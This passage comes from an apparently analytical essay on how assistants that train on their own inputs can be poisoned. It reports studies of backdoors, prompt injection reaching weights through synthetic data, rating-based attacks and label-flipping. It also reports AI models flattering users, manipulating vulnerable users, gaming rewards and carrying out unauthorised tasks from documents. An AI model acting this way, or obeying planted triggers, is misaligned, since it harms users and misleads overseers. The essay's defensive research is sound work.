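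change in log p(y) ≈ Σ (adapter change from message t) · (gradient of log p(y))

The dot stands for an inner product, which is positive when two changes point in broadly the same direction. The attacker's messages only have to move the weights in a direction that also makes the harmful answer more probable, so they don't have to contain that answer.

This is the closest published test of the danger to an assistant that trains on raw messages. Unlike with the example assistant, the attacker typed every message, including the last request, and the system discarded the adapter at the end of the session. Nobody has shown that a stranger's emails, mixed with 299 other items a day, would similarly change how the assistant answers its owner.

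Having a model write questions and answers from the text makes facts much easier to learn, as the table of results shows. It also rephrases any false claims an attacker has put in the text, so one false sentence about a supplier's bank details can become ten varied but consistent examples.

There is also evidence that poison can fail to spread through training data written by a poisoned model. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) poisoned a model and then used it to write training data for a second model. Less than 0.1 percent of the new data contained the poison, because the first model was answering ordinary questions, and at most 0.24 percent of the questions in the collections they checked touched the poisoned topics. Adding more of the same poison could not raise that share, although poison they designed to spread did get through. This protection depends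 on the attacker having no control over the questions. When a model writes questions about a stranger's email, the stranger has chosen the topic, so I expect little of this protection to remain.

Context distillation removes even the question writer's judgement. The same model plays two parts. As teacher it answers with the document in its context, and as student it answers without. Training then pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In the version by Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, the student writes an answer y to a question x, and the loss at each token is

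Σ student(v | x, y so far) × log [ student(v | x, y so far) / teacher(v | document, x, y so far) ]

where the sum runs over possible next tokens v. Suppose the owner asks whether an invoice needs checking. With a stranger's email in context the model answers "no" with probability 0.9, and without it 0.05. The loss is then about 2.0, and it reaches zero only when the model answers "no" with probability 0.9 without having the email in view. Whatever influence the email had on the answer, training copies it.

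The method can transfer instructions as well as facts. Ye and colleagues used it to train models on system prompts, the standing instructions that developers place before a conversation. On a task of recognising abusive posts, a three-billion-weight model scored 30.7 percent without the prompt and 69.5 percent with it. After training, the model scored 83.1 percent without the prompt. The prompts were helpful ones, and the models trained on them for 50 steps of 128 examples each, far more training than one email would normally get. For facts, *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) found on two sets of questions about documents that training on the student's answers worked consistently less well than training on the teacher's.

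A related technique skips the gradient steps. In *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), a second network reads a document once and produces an adapter for it. *Internalizer* (2026) does this for a model with 284 billion weights and documents of up to 4,096 tokens. A hostile document then determines its entire adapter, undiluted by other data. But if the operator keeps a separate adapter for each document and loads it only when needed, deleting that adapter removes the document's effect. This is impossible once a nightly update has mixed 300 items together.

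The last method lets the model propose its own training data. In SEAL, which Zweiger and colleagues built, the model writes a "self-edit" containing training examples and sometimes training settings. The system applies several self-edits, tests the resulting models and trains the original model to write more like the ones that worked. This training produced the 47.0 percent in the table. The test questions came with each passage, so the reward measured how well the model had absorbed the passage, not whether it was true. A model trained this way would presumably absorb false passages well too.

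On a set of visual puzzles, SEAL's model also chose the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. If an assistant chose these settings, hostile text could influence how strongly the assistant trains on it. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code. A developer can remove much of this risk by fixing the training settings in software that the model cannot change.

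### From a prompt injection to the weights

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, argue that when an agent trains on its own records, the temporary effect of a prompt injection becomes lasting. An outsider who can only send a message or plant a document could then achieve what used to require tampering with the model before its release. They did not run their own experiment to test this route for weight updates.

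Besides getting the assistant to train on a record of its own obedience, an attacker may be able to target the model that writes the training examples, which is less obvious. Suppose a stranger's email contains an instruction that has no effect on the assistant's daytime work. That night, software puts the email into the example writer's context and asks for ten questions and answers. If the writer follows the hidden instruction, the ten pairs will contain what the stranger wanted, in the system's usual clean style, and the adapter will be trained on them. A filter that searches the training set for suspicious instructions will find none, because the instruction is only in the email.

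The effect of an instruction in the text depends on how the text is converted into training data. With raw text, the instruction is just more text to predict, and training proceeds whether or not any model follows it. With context distillation, the teacher has to follow the instruction while answering, and the student then learns to behave the same way without the instruction in its context. With self-edits, the instruction may affect both the training examples and the training settings.

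The nearest experiment concerns stored code. In *EVOMAL* (2026), a coding agent reads a planted "skill", a reusable procedure that agents share, and imitates it by writing and storing a harmful skill of its own. The harm continued after the researchers removed the planted skill, and they judged screening by name, code or signature insufficient. The attack worked across six models, though a simple warning in the prompt was an effective mitigation. According to *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026), existing attacks on agents that learn from experience mostly target stored memories or the lessons agents write for themselves. There is therefore fairly good evidence that injected text gets rewritten and survives, but the claim that it then reaches the weights is still mostly inferred from how training works.

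A developer can limit the damage at the conversion step. If the example writer handles each item in a separate context, a hostile email can't affect the examples written from the other 299 items. The writer should have no tools, since it doesn't need any. Each example should also record the source of everything that was in the writer's context.

### Web pages that change after someone has checked them

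A list of approved websites gives less protection than it seems to, because the content at an address can change. Carlini and colleagues showed this with datasets that contain captions and image addresses, from which each user downloads the images. Some of the domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and serve new images. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, the share ranged from 0.02 to 0.79 percent across the ten datasets they studied. They called this split-view poisoning, because the person who checks the data and the person who trains on it see different content.

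The other attack by Carlini and colleagues, frontrunning, needs only brief control of a page. Wikipedia publishes periodic copies of its articles, and the articles were copied in a predictable order, so an attacker could make an edit just before a page was copied. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but the copy keeps the bad version. The remedies for the two attacks were cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints that reveal any change to a file), and random timing or a delay before new edits enter a copy. Six of the ten datasets adopted the hashes after they contacted the maintainers.

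Those findings date from 2023, when Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind. The general problem remains. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, lists both techniques, and *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) describes search agents as highly susceptible to poisoned documents when they read unverified pages.

For the example assistant, split-view poisoning is possible if the software records only a page's address during the day and downloads the page again at night. The software should save the text the assistant read, with a hash, and train on that copy. This doesn't help if the page was already hostile, or if the site sends automated readers a different version than it sends people. Frontrunning is a concern for any source that people can edit and then restore, such as a shared document. A fixed training hour makes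 the timing easy to guess. Outsiders may also be able to influence MetaClaw's schedule, because the system can train during meetings on its user's calendar, and outsiders can send invitations.

### Sorting the 300 daily items

Suppose the example assistant's owner works at a small company, and her 300 items divide as follows. Each item goes in the column of the least trusted person whose text it could contain.

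| Source | Items | Owner only | Colleagues | Known outside contacts | Anyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations and corrections | 70 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Email | 90 | 0 | 45 | 25 | 20 |
| Calendar invitations | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Shared documents | 50 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Web pages | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Tool outputs, mostly web searches | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 300 | 40 | 103 | 35 | 122 |

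The numbers are invented, but the pattern is probably common. Even among the owner's 70 conversations, which look like the safest source, 30 include text from elsewhere because she pasted it in or the assistant quoted it. Only 13 percent of the items come from her alone, and 41 percent could contain text from anyone on the internet.

If the assistant logs a summary and a reply along with a stranger's daily email, the stranger accounts for three of the 300 items, or 1 percent, instead of one. When the model trains on raw text, a longer email also gives the stranger a larger share. If the email has 3,000 tokens and the other items average 300, it makes up 3.2 percent of the day's tokens. This is one reason to cap how much any single sender can contribute.

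Now suppose a million such users share one model, which trains on all 300 million daily items:

| What the stranger does each day | Share of a personal adapter's new items | Share of the shared model's new items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emails one user | 1 in 300, for that user | 1 in 300 million |
| Emails 1,000 users | 1 in 300, for each of them | 1 in 300,000 |
| Emails all million users | 1 in 300, for everyone | 1 in 300 |
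| Opens an account and fills it with 300 items | None of anyone else's | About 1 in a million |

The shared model dilutes a single email a million times more than a personal adapter does. But unlike personal adapters, it lets the attacker write to the training data from his own account, where no other user will ever see the text.

An attacker's share of all the training text can be misleading, however, when the attack concerns a rare topic, as it did with spam filters. Over two weeks, the stranger sends the owner 14 emails about a supplier that has sent her five honest ones. He has therefore written 74 percent of her adapter's new emails about that supplier. If 200 users of a shared model have each received five honest emails from that supplier, his share falls to 1.4 percent. If she is the supplier's only customer among the million users, his share stays at 74 percent.

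## Poisoning through ratings and other feedback

Ratings influence which text a model learns to repeat, and anyone with an account on a shared assistant can usually submit them. An attacker can use ratings to reinforce words that the assistant itself produced.

### From a rating to a weight change

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, software turns feedback into a number called the reward, for example +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The training step then changes the weights by

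learning rate × reward × gradient of log p(response)

where p(response) is the probability that the model gave to its whole response. The user contributes only the sign of the reward, which applies to every part of the response. If she gives a thumbs-up to a helpful 500-token answer without noticing a false sentence in the middle, training reinforces the false sentence along with the rest.

A rating can only act on something the model has already said. Suppose a model gives answer A half the time and answer B half the time, and a single weight determines the probability of each. With a learning rate of 0.5, far larger than real ones, one thumbs-up for A raises its probability from 50 to 56 percent. If the model already gave A 99 percent of the time, the same thumbs-up would barely change that probability.

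Two common methods train on ratings without calculating a reward first. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) uses single ratings, and DPO (direct preference optimisation) uses pairs of responses of which someone preferred one. Both start from r(y) = log p(y) − log p₀(y), which measures how much more probable response y has become than it was under the starting model p₀:

KTO loss = 1 − σ(f · β · (r(y) − z))

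DPO loss = −log σ(β · (r(preferred) − r(rejected)))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, f is +1 or −1 depending on the rating, β is a small constant, and z measures how far the whole model has moved. Swapping the two responses in a DPO pair reverses the direction of training, so an attacker who can change labels doesn't have to write anything.

Large services often train a separate reward model to predict users' ratings, and then train the assistant to score well on it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta with the heart that users can attach to a chatbot's message. Only about 0.1 percent of messages received a heart, so they sampled the reward model's training data to make 10 percent of its messages ones with hearts. A message with a heart was therefore over a hundred times more likely to enter the data than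 one without. The reward model then scored responses to other people's prompts, which spread each heart's influence well beyond its own conversation.

Many systems infer ratings from users' behaviour instead of asking for them. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open prototype for code completion that counts pressing the Tab key as acceptance. It counts a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or does nothing for ten seconds, even if they were only thinking.

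In OpenClaw-RL, a judge model scores each of the assistant's actions +1, 0 or −1 based on what follows it, either the user's reply or a tool's output. It does this several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the reply contains a correction, the judge rewrites it as a hint, which the assistant learns by context distillation. A correction can therefore teach the assistant much more than a thumbs-down. Because tool outputs also count, a web page worded like a report of success might cause the judge to reward the assistant's last action. This risk is a guess based on the design, but a developer can rule it out by keeping outsiders' text from reaching the judge.

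### An attack that uses only prompts and votes

A chatbot's ordinary users choose their prompts and ratings but can't write its responses. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a user could still plant false claims in the model. The simulated attacker sends prompts that lead the model to give sometimes a true answer and sometimes a false one, then upvotes the false answers and downvotes the true ones. The operator later trains the model on these votes.

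They used two models with seven billion weights each and report their main results for one of them, Zephyr-7B-beta. They trained an adapter, mostly with KTO, on 2,000 rated examples. Of these, 10 percent were poisoned and the rest came from a public dataset. They then tested the model without the attacker's prompts. The revised paper reports these results:

| What the attacker wanted | Form of the test | Poisoned examples | Result |
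| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False claim about a made-up animal | Choice of two answers | 200 of 2,000 | 51–65%, up from 5% |
| Fake financial news | Choice of two answers | 200 of 2,000 | 81%, up from 34% |
| Fake financial news | Choice of two answers | 100, with 10,000 clean ones | 73%, up from 34% |
| Insecure code | Choice of two answers | 200 of 2,000 | 53% |
| Insecure code | Open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
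| False facts | Open-ended | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Model kept its earlier answers |
| False facts | Open-ended | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |
| False claim about a made-up animal, with DPO | Choice of two answers | 200 of 2,000 | 11% |
| False claim about a made-up animal, with DPO | Open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | 5% |

The multiple-choice results are weaker than they look because each question had only two answers, so a model choosing at random would pick the false one half the time. At 51 percent, the model no longer favored the true answer but chose the two about equally often. The 65 percent figure came from prompts that also included the question the attacker wanted to influence. The fake news results are clearly above chance, though the untrained model already chose the fake headline a third of the time.

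The false facts hardly appeared in answers to open-ended questions, which are most of what users ask assistants. With the same training method, the model repeated the falsehood in 93 percent of open-ended answers when Hillel and colleagues put the plain question and the false answer directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do. In the attack through ratings, each false answer followed one of the attacker's peculiar prompts, so the model probably learned to give the answer mainly after prompts like those.

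The most worrying result is that the model wrote insecure code in open-ended answers after only 200 poisoned examples. This code skipped the check that a program is talking to the genuine website. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than teaching it a new fact. If so, poisoned ratings threaten an assistant's habits, such as asking before it sends a file, more than its knowledge.

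The paper calls the DPO results "comparable" to those with KTO, but 11 percent is far below 51 to 65 percent. The wording is also unclear about whether 11 percent is the final rate or the increase. The researchers built the interaction logs themselves and did not attack a running service, so the experiment did not test whether a company's existing checks would have caught the votes.

Still, casting 100 votes takes little work. In the fake-news tests, success depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, as other researchers have found for poisoned documents. The attacker also benefits when users rate few of their conversations. If a million users each have 70 conversations a day with a shared model and rate 0.1 percent of them, the operator collects 70,000 ratings a day. An attacker's 100 votes are then 1 in 700 of the day's ratings, but come from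 only 1 in 700,000 conversations. The example assistant is safer in this respect because only its owner can rate it.

### Attackers who can change preference labels

An attacker with access to the preference data can do much more. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a trigger to some prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected responses, so that the model would learn to comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger appeared. In a model with 1.7 billion weights trained by DPO, swapping 1.5 percent of the pairs gave an attack success rate of 92.8 percent, and swapping 2 percent gave 100 percent. The attack in LLM Hypnosis worked less well with DPO than with KTO, but choosing DPO does not protect against an attacker who can alter labels.

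Training through a separate reward model was more resistant. Even swapping 5 percent of the reward model's pairs had almost no effect by itself. Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned an earlier stage, in which the model trained on example answers. Poisoning up to 4 percent of the refusals in that stage had no effect after clean DPO. But when they poisoned only 0.5 percent of the refusals, about 22 examples, and then swapped 1 percent of the DPO pairs, the attack succeeded every time. In the larger models, poisoning the reward model also worked if the earlier stage had been poisoned. A developer whose assistant trains on both documents and ratings should therefore test attacks that use both, because each may look harmless alone.

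Sanderson and colleagues note that some reinforcement learning takes its rewards from fixed rules, such as whether code passes its tests, and so has no preference labels to poison. An attacker could still supply the rule if the training service lets customers do so. *Bait* (2026) describes commercial services in which the customer provides the reward function, and a harmful one can train away an agent's safety behaviour. In the proposed defence, the provider mixes known harmful answers into those it sends for scoring. If the customer's function rewards them, the provider reverses the reward during training.

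### When honest feedback changes a model for the worse

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of feedback harming a deployed model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish a test of the ratings' effect alone.

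Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Users' approval is poor evidence when the suspected fault is sycophancy. The company completed the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

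In an experiment at Meta, Han and colleagues measured a similar effect more directly. They combined the reward model that predicts hearts with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, tried two weights for it, and tested each version on at least a million live prompts. With the lower weight, users gave 9.7 percent more hearts, but the helpfulness score fell by 4 percent. With the higher weight, hearts rose by 28 percent and helpfulness fell by 16 percent. The model also began to end conversations unnecessarily. Users often give a heart when saying goodbye, and the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent. The reward model also penalised some justified refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a refusal.

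Cursor found that implicit feedback has loopholes too. Besides learning to make broken tool calls, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues report that the rate of edits would have fallen steeply if they had not noticed the trend and changed the reward. They argue that such exploits are harder to hide in live use than in simulations, because real users complain when their work isn't done. This is reasonable for accidental loopholes, but a deliberate attacker is also a user and will reward the behaviour that others would complain about.

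Complaints can also be too rare to notice. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated users, some of whom gave positive feedback when manipulated. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. An operator looking at average ratings could easily miss the manipulation.

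For a personal assistant, the most relevant experiment involves neither an attacker in training nor a dishonest rating. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, simulated an owner who asks her agent to read a document and carry out the task described in it. When the agent does so, she thanks it. OpenClaw-RL turned this praise into 64 updates of an adapter. The researchers then gave the agent new documents containing similar tasks, but the owner asked only for a report or summary. A program checked whether the agent carried out the task anyway:

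| Model | Unauthorised tasks carried out before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.2% | 18.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.2% | 46.5% |
| Inkling-Small | 3.0% | 6.0% |

The praise was deserved, but it reinforced following the document's instructions without showing the model that the owner's permission mattered. A stranger could then exploit the habit through prompt injection without touching the training data. The habit increased in only 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, but the increase could be sudden. On one task, GPT-OSS-120B went from obeying 27.5 percent of the injected instructions to 75 percent within eight updates. The series of conversations were short and simulated, so they don't show how fast the habit would grow over months of mixed use.

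### Safeguards for ratings

Hillel and colleagues did not test a defence. One obvious defence is to cap how many ratings from one account can enter an update. With a cap of five, an attacker who wants 100 poisoned ratings needs 20 accounts. This makes the attack harder, but fake accounts are a familiar problem on recommender sites, so the cap would also need some check on who opens accounts. None of the studies above measured how much a cap helps.

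A developer could also give less weight to ratings when the prompt contains the answer that the user then praises. The attack in LLM Hypnosis depends on such prompts, and software could detect them by looking for long overlaps between the prompt and the praised response. Honest users would trigger this check too, for instance by pasting in a paragraph and asking for light edits. Their ratings could still train the assistant's editing without counting as evidence that the paragraph is true. None of these studies tested this defense.

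Requiring agreement between unrelated users has better evidence, although it comes from fact-checking. Community Notes, on the social network X, shows a note about a misleading post only if people who usually disagree both rate it helpful. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, added a weight for each rater. They model the rating that person i gives to note j as

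rating = μ + αᵢ + ρᵢβⱼ + γᵢδⱼ

Here μ is the average rating, αᵢ is how generously the person rates in general, βⱼ is the note's quality, and γᵢδⱼ is how well the note fits the person's politics. The new term ρᵢ measures how closely the person's ratings follow quality after the model accounts for the other terms. Someone who rates at random or purely by party gets a low ρᵢ and loses influence.

They tested this on 45 million real ratings, adding simulated groups of 10 to 80 established raters who voted down good notes from the other side. The attacked notes' scores moved 8 to 39 percent less than under the standard method, which is useful, but most of the attack's effect remained. The standard method also has a weakness with new accounts, because it assumes they are politically neutral until they have rated enough notes, and it gives a lot of weight to support from apparently neutral people.

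To apply the method to an assistant, the operator would first have to group similar responses, because two users rarely receive the same response, whereas hundreds of people may rate the same note. The example assistant has only one rater, so her ratings can't be compared with anyone else's.

Another defence limits the damage from false labels without trying to identify them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) calculates how strongly each DPO pair would affect training if someone had swapped its two responses. For the simplified models it analyses, this is β times the length of the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The operator chooses K, the largest number of swapped pairs he expects, and drops or reduces the weight of the K pairs with the highest values. Tests on three public preference datasets used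 mainly these simplified models. Dropping pairs helped most when the attacker had swapped the influential ones, but it also discards honest pairs that may be informative. The guarantee covers swapped labels in an existing dataset, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who adds new prompts and votes.

Monitoring can catch clumsy attacks. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for high submission rates, ratings that arrive at fixed intervals, and sudden shifts in ratings from one region or range of internet addresses, such as a 400 percent rise in top ratings for one tool. A patient attacker who cast five votes from each of 20 accounts would probably show none of these signs.

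Han and colleagues at Meta used a small safety classifier to remove examples in which users had rewarded unsafe answers, but this barely changed the reward model's bias against refusals. They kept the adversarial examples and relied on the separate safety reward instead. Limiting the weight of user ratings was more useful, since the lower-weight version showed no obvious exploits in the live test. They did not test either measure against a coordinated attack.

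To prevent the harm from honest praise, the feedback has to include cases in which the right action was to do nothing. Wang and colleagues tested this on a version of their agent that learns written skills and keeps its weights fixed. After 12 conversations with praise for carrying out tasks, the agent obeyed 35.8 percent of injected instructions. Adding 12 conversations with praise for reading ordinary documents barely changed the rate, to 35.0 percent. When those added documents contained a task and the agent earned praise for leaving it alone, the rate fell to 5.8 percent. Whether this works as well for weight updates is still an open question, but it would take little effort to try in the example assistant. For every rewarded task from a document, the developer could add an example in which the owner asked only for a summary and the assistant gave her one.

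## Estimating what poisoned text can change and how much of it is needed

A stranger who sends one email a day supplies 1 in 300 of the example assistant's new items. Whether that is enough depends on what the stranger wants to change and on how much unpoisoned text in the same training data covers the same situation. In published experiments, ten poisoned examples got a model to recommend a particular product in most of its answers on a subject, while changing a model's general character took thousands. The second factor explains much of the difference between results that seem to conflict.

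### A behaviour that appears after a trigger

The largest experiments concern pre-training, the long first training on general text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each an ordinary passage followed by a trigger and then random tokens. The backdoor, more a nuisance than a danger, was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They chose it partly because they could measure it in a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

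They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is high for gibberish. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, and with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not visibly protect it.

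In a second series of runs, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were packed into the same batch (the set of examples used for one gradient step). Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of successive steps containing some poison matters as well as the total number of poisoned examples.

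Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to a nightly update. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed the request, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. The simplest formula they found that fitted the results well was

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

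where n is the size of the training set and k the number of poisoned examples in it. It gives these values:

| Poisoned examples | Training set of 1,000 | 9,000 | 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 40 | 85% | 84% | 84% |

By this formula, an attacker who succeeds 61 percent of the time with 20 poisoned examples in 1,000 needs only three or four more to succeed as often in 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well, so the table is a rough guide even for this one model.

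They repeated the test through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made the model answer in German after the trigger more than 80 percent of the time, whether the training set had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to pass 80 percent at the highest learning rate they tried, but the attack needed 90 at a rate 16 times lower.

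These backdoors were also precise. One Llama model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that included the trigger and none that lacked it. It refused 93 percent of those that contained a phrase similar to the trigger. Souly and colleagues stress that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic later training.

### Why false facts can take more

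Planting a false fact looks much harder at first. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued training four models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, only on statements about 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France. They wrote true and false versions of each fact in many styles, from encyclopedia entries to forum posts.

| Share of statements that were false | Answers that gave the false version |
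| --- | --- |
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | Over 55%, and about 64% at most |

Churina and colleagues report the figure of over 55 percent in their abstract for poisoned shares of 50 to 100 percent, but their detailed results reach it only at shares of 90 percent and above.

So 250 documents in a corpus of billions of tokens planted a backdoor, while a model trained on as many false statements as true ones mostly gave the true answer or neither answer. This is probably because no other training data contradicts what the poisoned documents teach about a new trigger. A simplified mathematical model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a single weight w sets the probability p of the attacker's answer in one situation, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). With a learning rate η, an example of the attacker's answer raises w by η(1 − p), an example of the correct answer lowers it by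 ηp, and an unrelated example doesn't change it.

If p starts at 0.001 and η is 0.1, about 79 poisoned examples bring p to one half, whether they are mixed with a thousand unrelated examples or a billion. Doubling the learning rate halves the number to about 40. But if a fraction ρ of the examples about this situation give the attacker's answer and the rest give the correct one, their effects cancel when ρ(1 − p) = (1 − ρ)p, which means p = ρ. More training on the same mixture then leaves p unchanged.

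A made-up trigger appears only in the attacker's documents, so ρ is 1 however small their share of all the documents. For the capital of France in the even mixture, ρ is one half. The measured rates of false answers were below these limits, partly because roughly a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version. In a real model, unrelated examples do change shared weights a little, which may be why the attacker in the fine-tuning tests needed a few more examples as the amount of clean data grew.

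The same reasoning suggests that a model's existing knowledge protects it less than honest text in the current training data does. When every statement was false, Churina and colleagues saw answers shift after about 100,000 tokens, or some 2,000 per fact, compared with the 420,000 tokens of gibberish in the pre-training attack. The change tended to come suddenly after a long stable period, so a defender watching for gradual drift might see little before the answer flips.

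One of their findings does not fit this account well. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, although rarely seen topics were the easiest to attack in spam filters and recommenders. Both results can be true, because every fact in this experiment received the same mixture of true and false statements, whereas in an inbox the mixture differs from topic to topic. For the stranger who wrote 74 percent of the new emails about a supplier, ρ is 0.74, so if all his emails gave a false account number, the simplified model would end up more likely to give that number than the correct one.

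### A name or product in one kind of task

An attacker may want to add something to the assistant's answers without contradicting anything. For example, a seller might want the assistant to mention one hotel whenever the assistant's owner plans a trip, and the rest of the answer could still be correct.

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, tested this kind of insertion on 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion weights. They trained each on 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks, plus ten poisoned examples of a creative task, such as writing a poem from a title. The poisoned answers included a chosen year, animal, place or person, and the task itself served as the trigger. Averaged over all the models and 16 versions of the attack, the chosen item appeared in 38.8 percent of new poems. In its best version, the attack inserted the item more than 70 percent of the time in 11 of the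 12 models. The item appeared in about 0.5 percent of answers to other tasks, and scores on standard tests hardly changed.

The 20 ordinary tasks did not include the targeted one, so all ten examples of it were poisoned. As with a new trigger, nothing in the training data contradicted them. An owner who often asks for poems would supply clean examples, but the experiment doesn't show how many would be needed to counteract the ten poisoned ones.

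With a fixed word, mentioning it five times in each poisoned answer gave 57.7 percent success, against 26.0 percent for one mention. Longer outputs were harder to poison, with success in the single-mention version falling from 33.7 percent for answers of 100 words to 11.4 percent for answers of 1,000. Success also varied by type of request. It averaged 39 percent for the poem task, whose inputs averaged three words, and 12 percent for a task that asked for a story built from given facts, whose inputs averaged 56 words. A question like "where should I stay in Lisbon?" is therefore probably more exposed than a request to summarise a contract, because the contract determines most of the answer.

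The models sometimes learned a general rule from the poisoned examples. In one version, the ten poisoned examples contained seven different years from a certain range. The trained models used 39 different years on average, and 82 percent of the years they produced had never appeared in those examples. An auditor who looked only for the exact words of a known poisoned item would miss most of these years.

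In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues poisoned the reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer, which are a less visible part of the data. They altered these steps in 1 percent of the examples and left the questions and correct final answers unchanged. Most tests used a model with 14 billion weights and 1,000 training examples, ten of them poisoned. None of the training questions were of the kind the attacker targeted.

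| What the attacker wanted | Subject of the poisoned examples | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommend an invented chemistry textbook | Chemistry | 79% |
| Recommend a particular VPN, a service that hides a user's internet address | Chemistry | 69% |
| Describe a basic concept in chemistry wrongly | Chemistry | 43% |
| Exaggerate the anonymity that VPNs provide | Chemistry | 22% |
| Use an unverified software package in one kind of program | Other programming tasks (200 of 20,000) | 98% |

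With the same dose and method, poisoning worked about two or three times as often for recommendations as for false ideas. Chaudhari and colleagues think this is because false ideas compete with correct information from pre-training, whereas the base model had no pre-training information about an invented textbook. Ten examples were still enough to make a false idea about an established concept appear in 43 percent of answers. An attacker therefore doesn't always need to control half of the training data to spread a falsehood, and defenders shouldn't treat the *Layer of Truth* figures as a threshold.

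The poisoned models also scored 6 to 13 percentage points higher than the original model on three reasoning tests. The gain came from the reasoning examples as a whole, since the original model had trained on none of them and the scores stayed stable as the share of poison varied. But an operator who accepts any update that raises test scores would have accepted the poisoned models. This result matters most for assistants that train on records of their own reasoning, because an outsider can normally influence an assistant's reasoning only through its context.

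### Harmful actions by an agent

An agent with access to a computer can do damage before anyone reads its answer. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and models can get coding agents to run an attacker's commands. The same month, *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and Northeastern University, measured how much poisoned data such an attack takes.

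They trained adapters for two models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, on about 2,400 records of solved programming tasks plus poisoned records. In a poisoned record, a trigger appeared in something the agent read, and the agent then issued a harmful command. The command deleted the user's files, leaked everything the user typed at the command line, or gave the attacker remote access.

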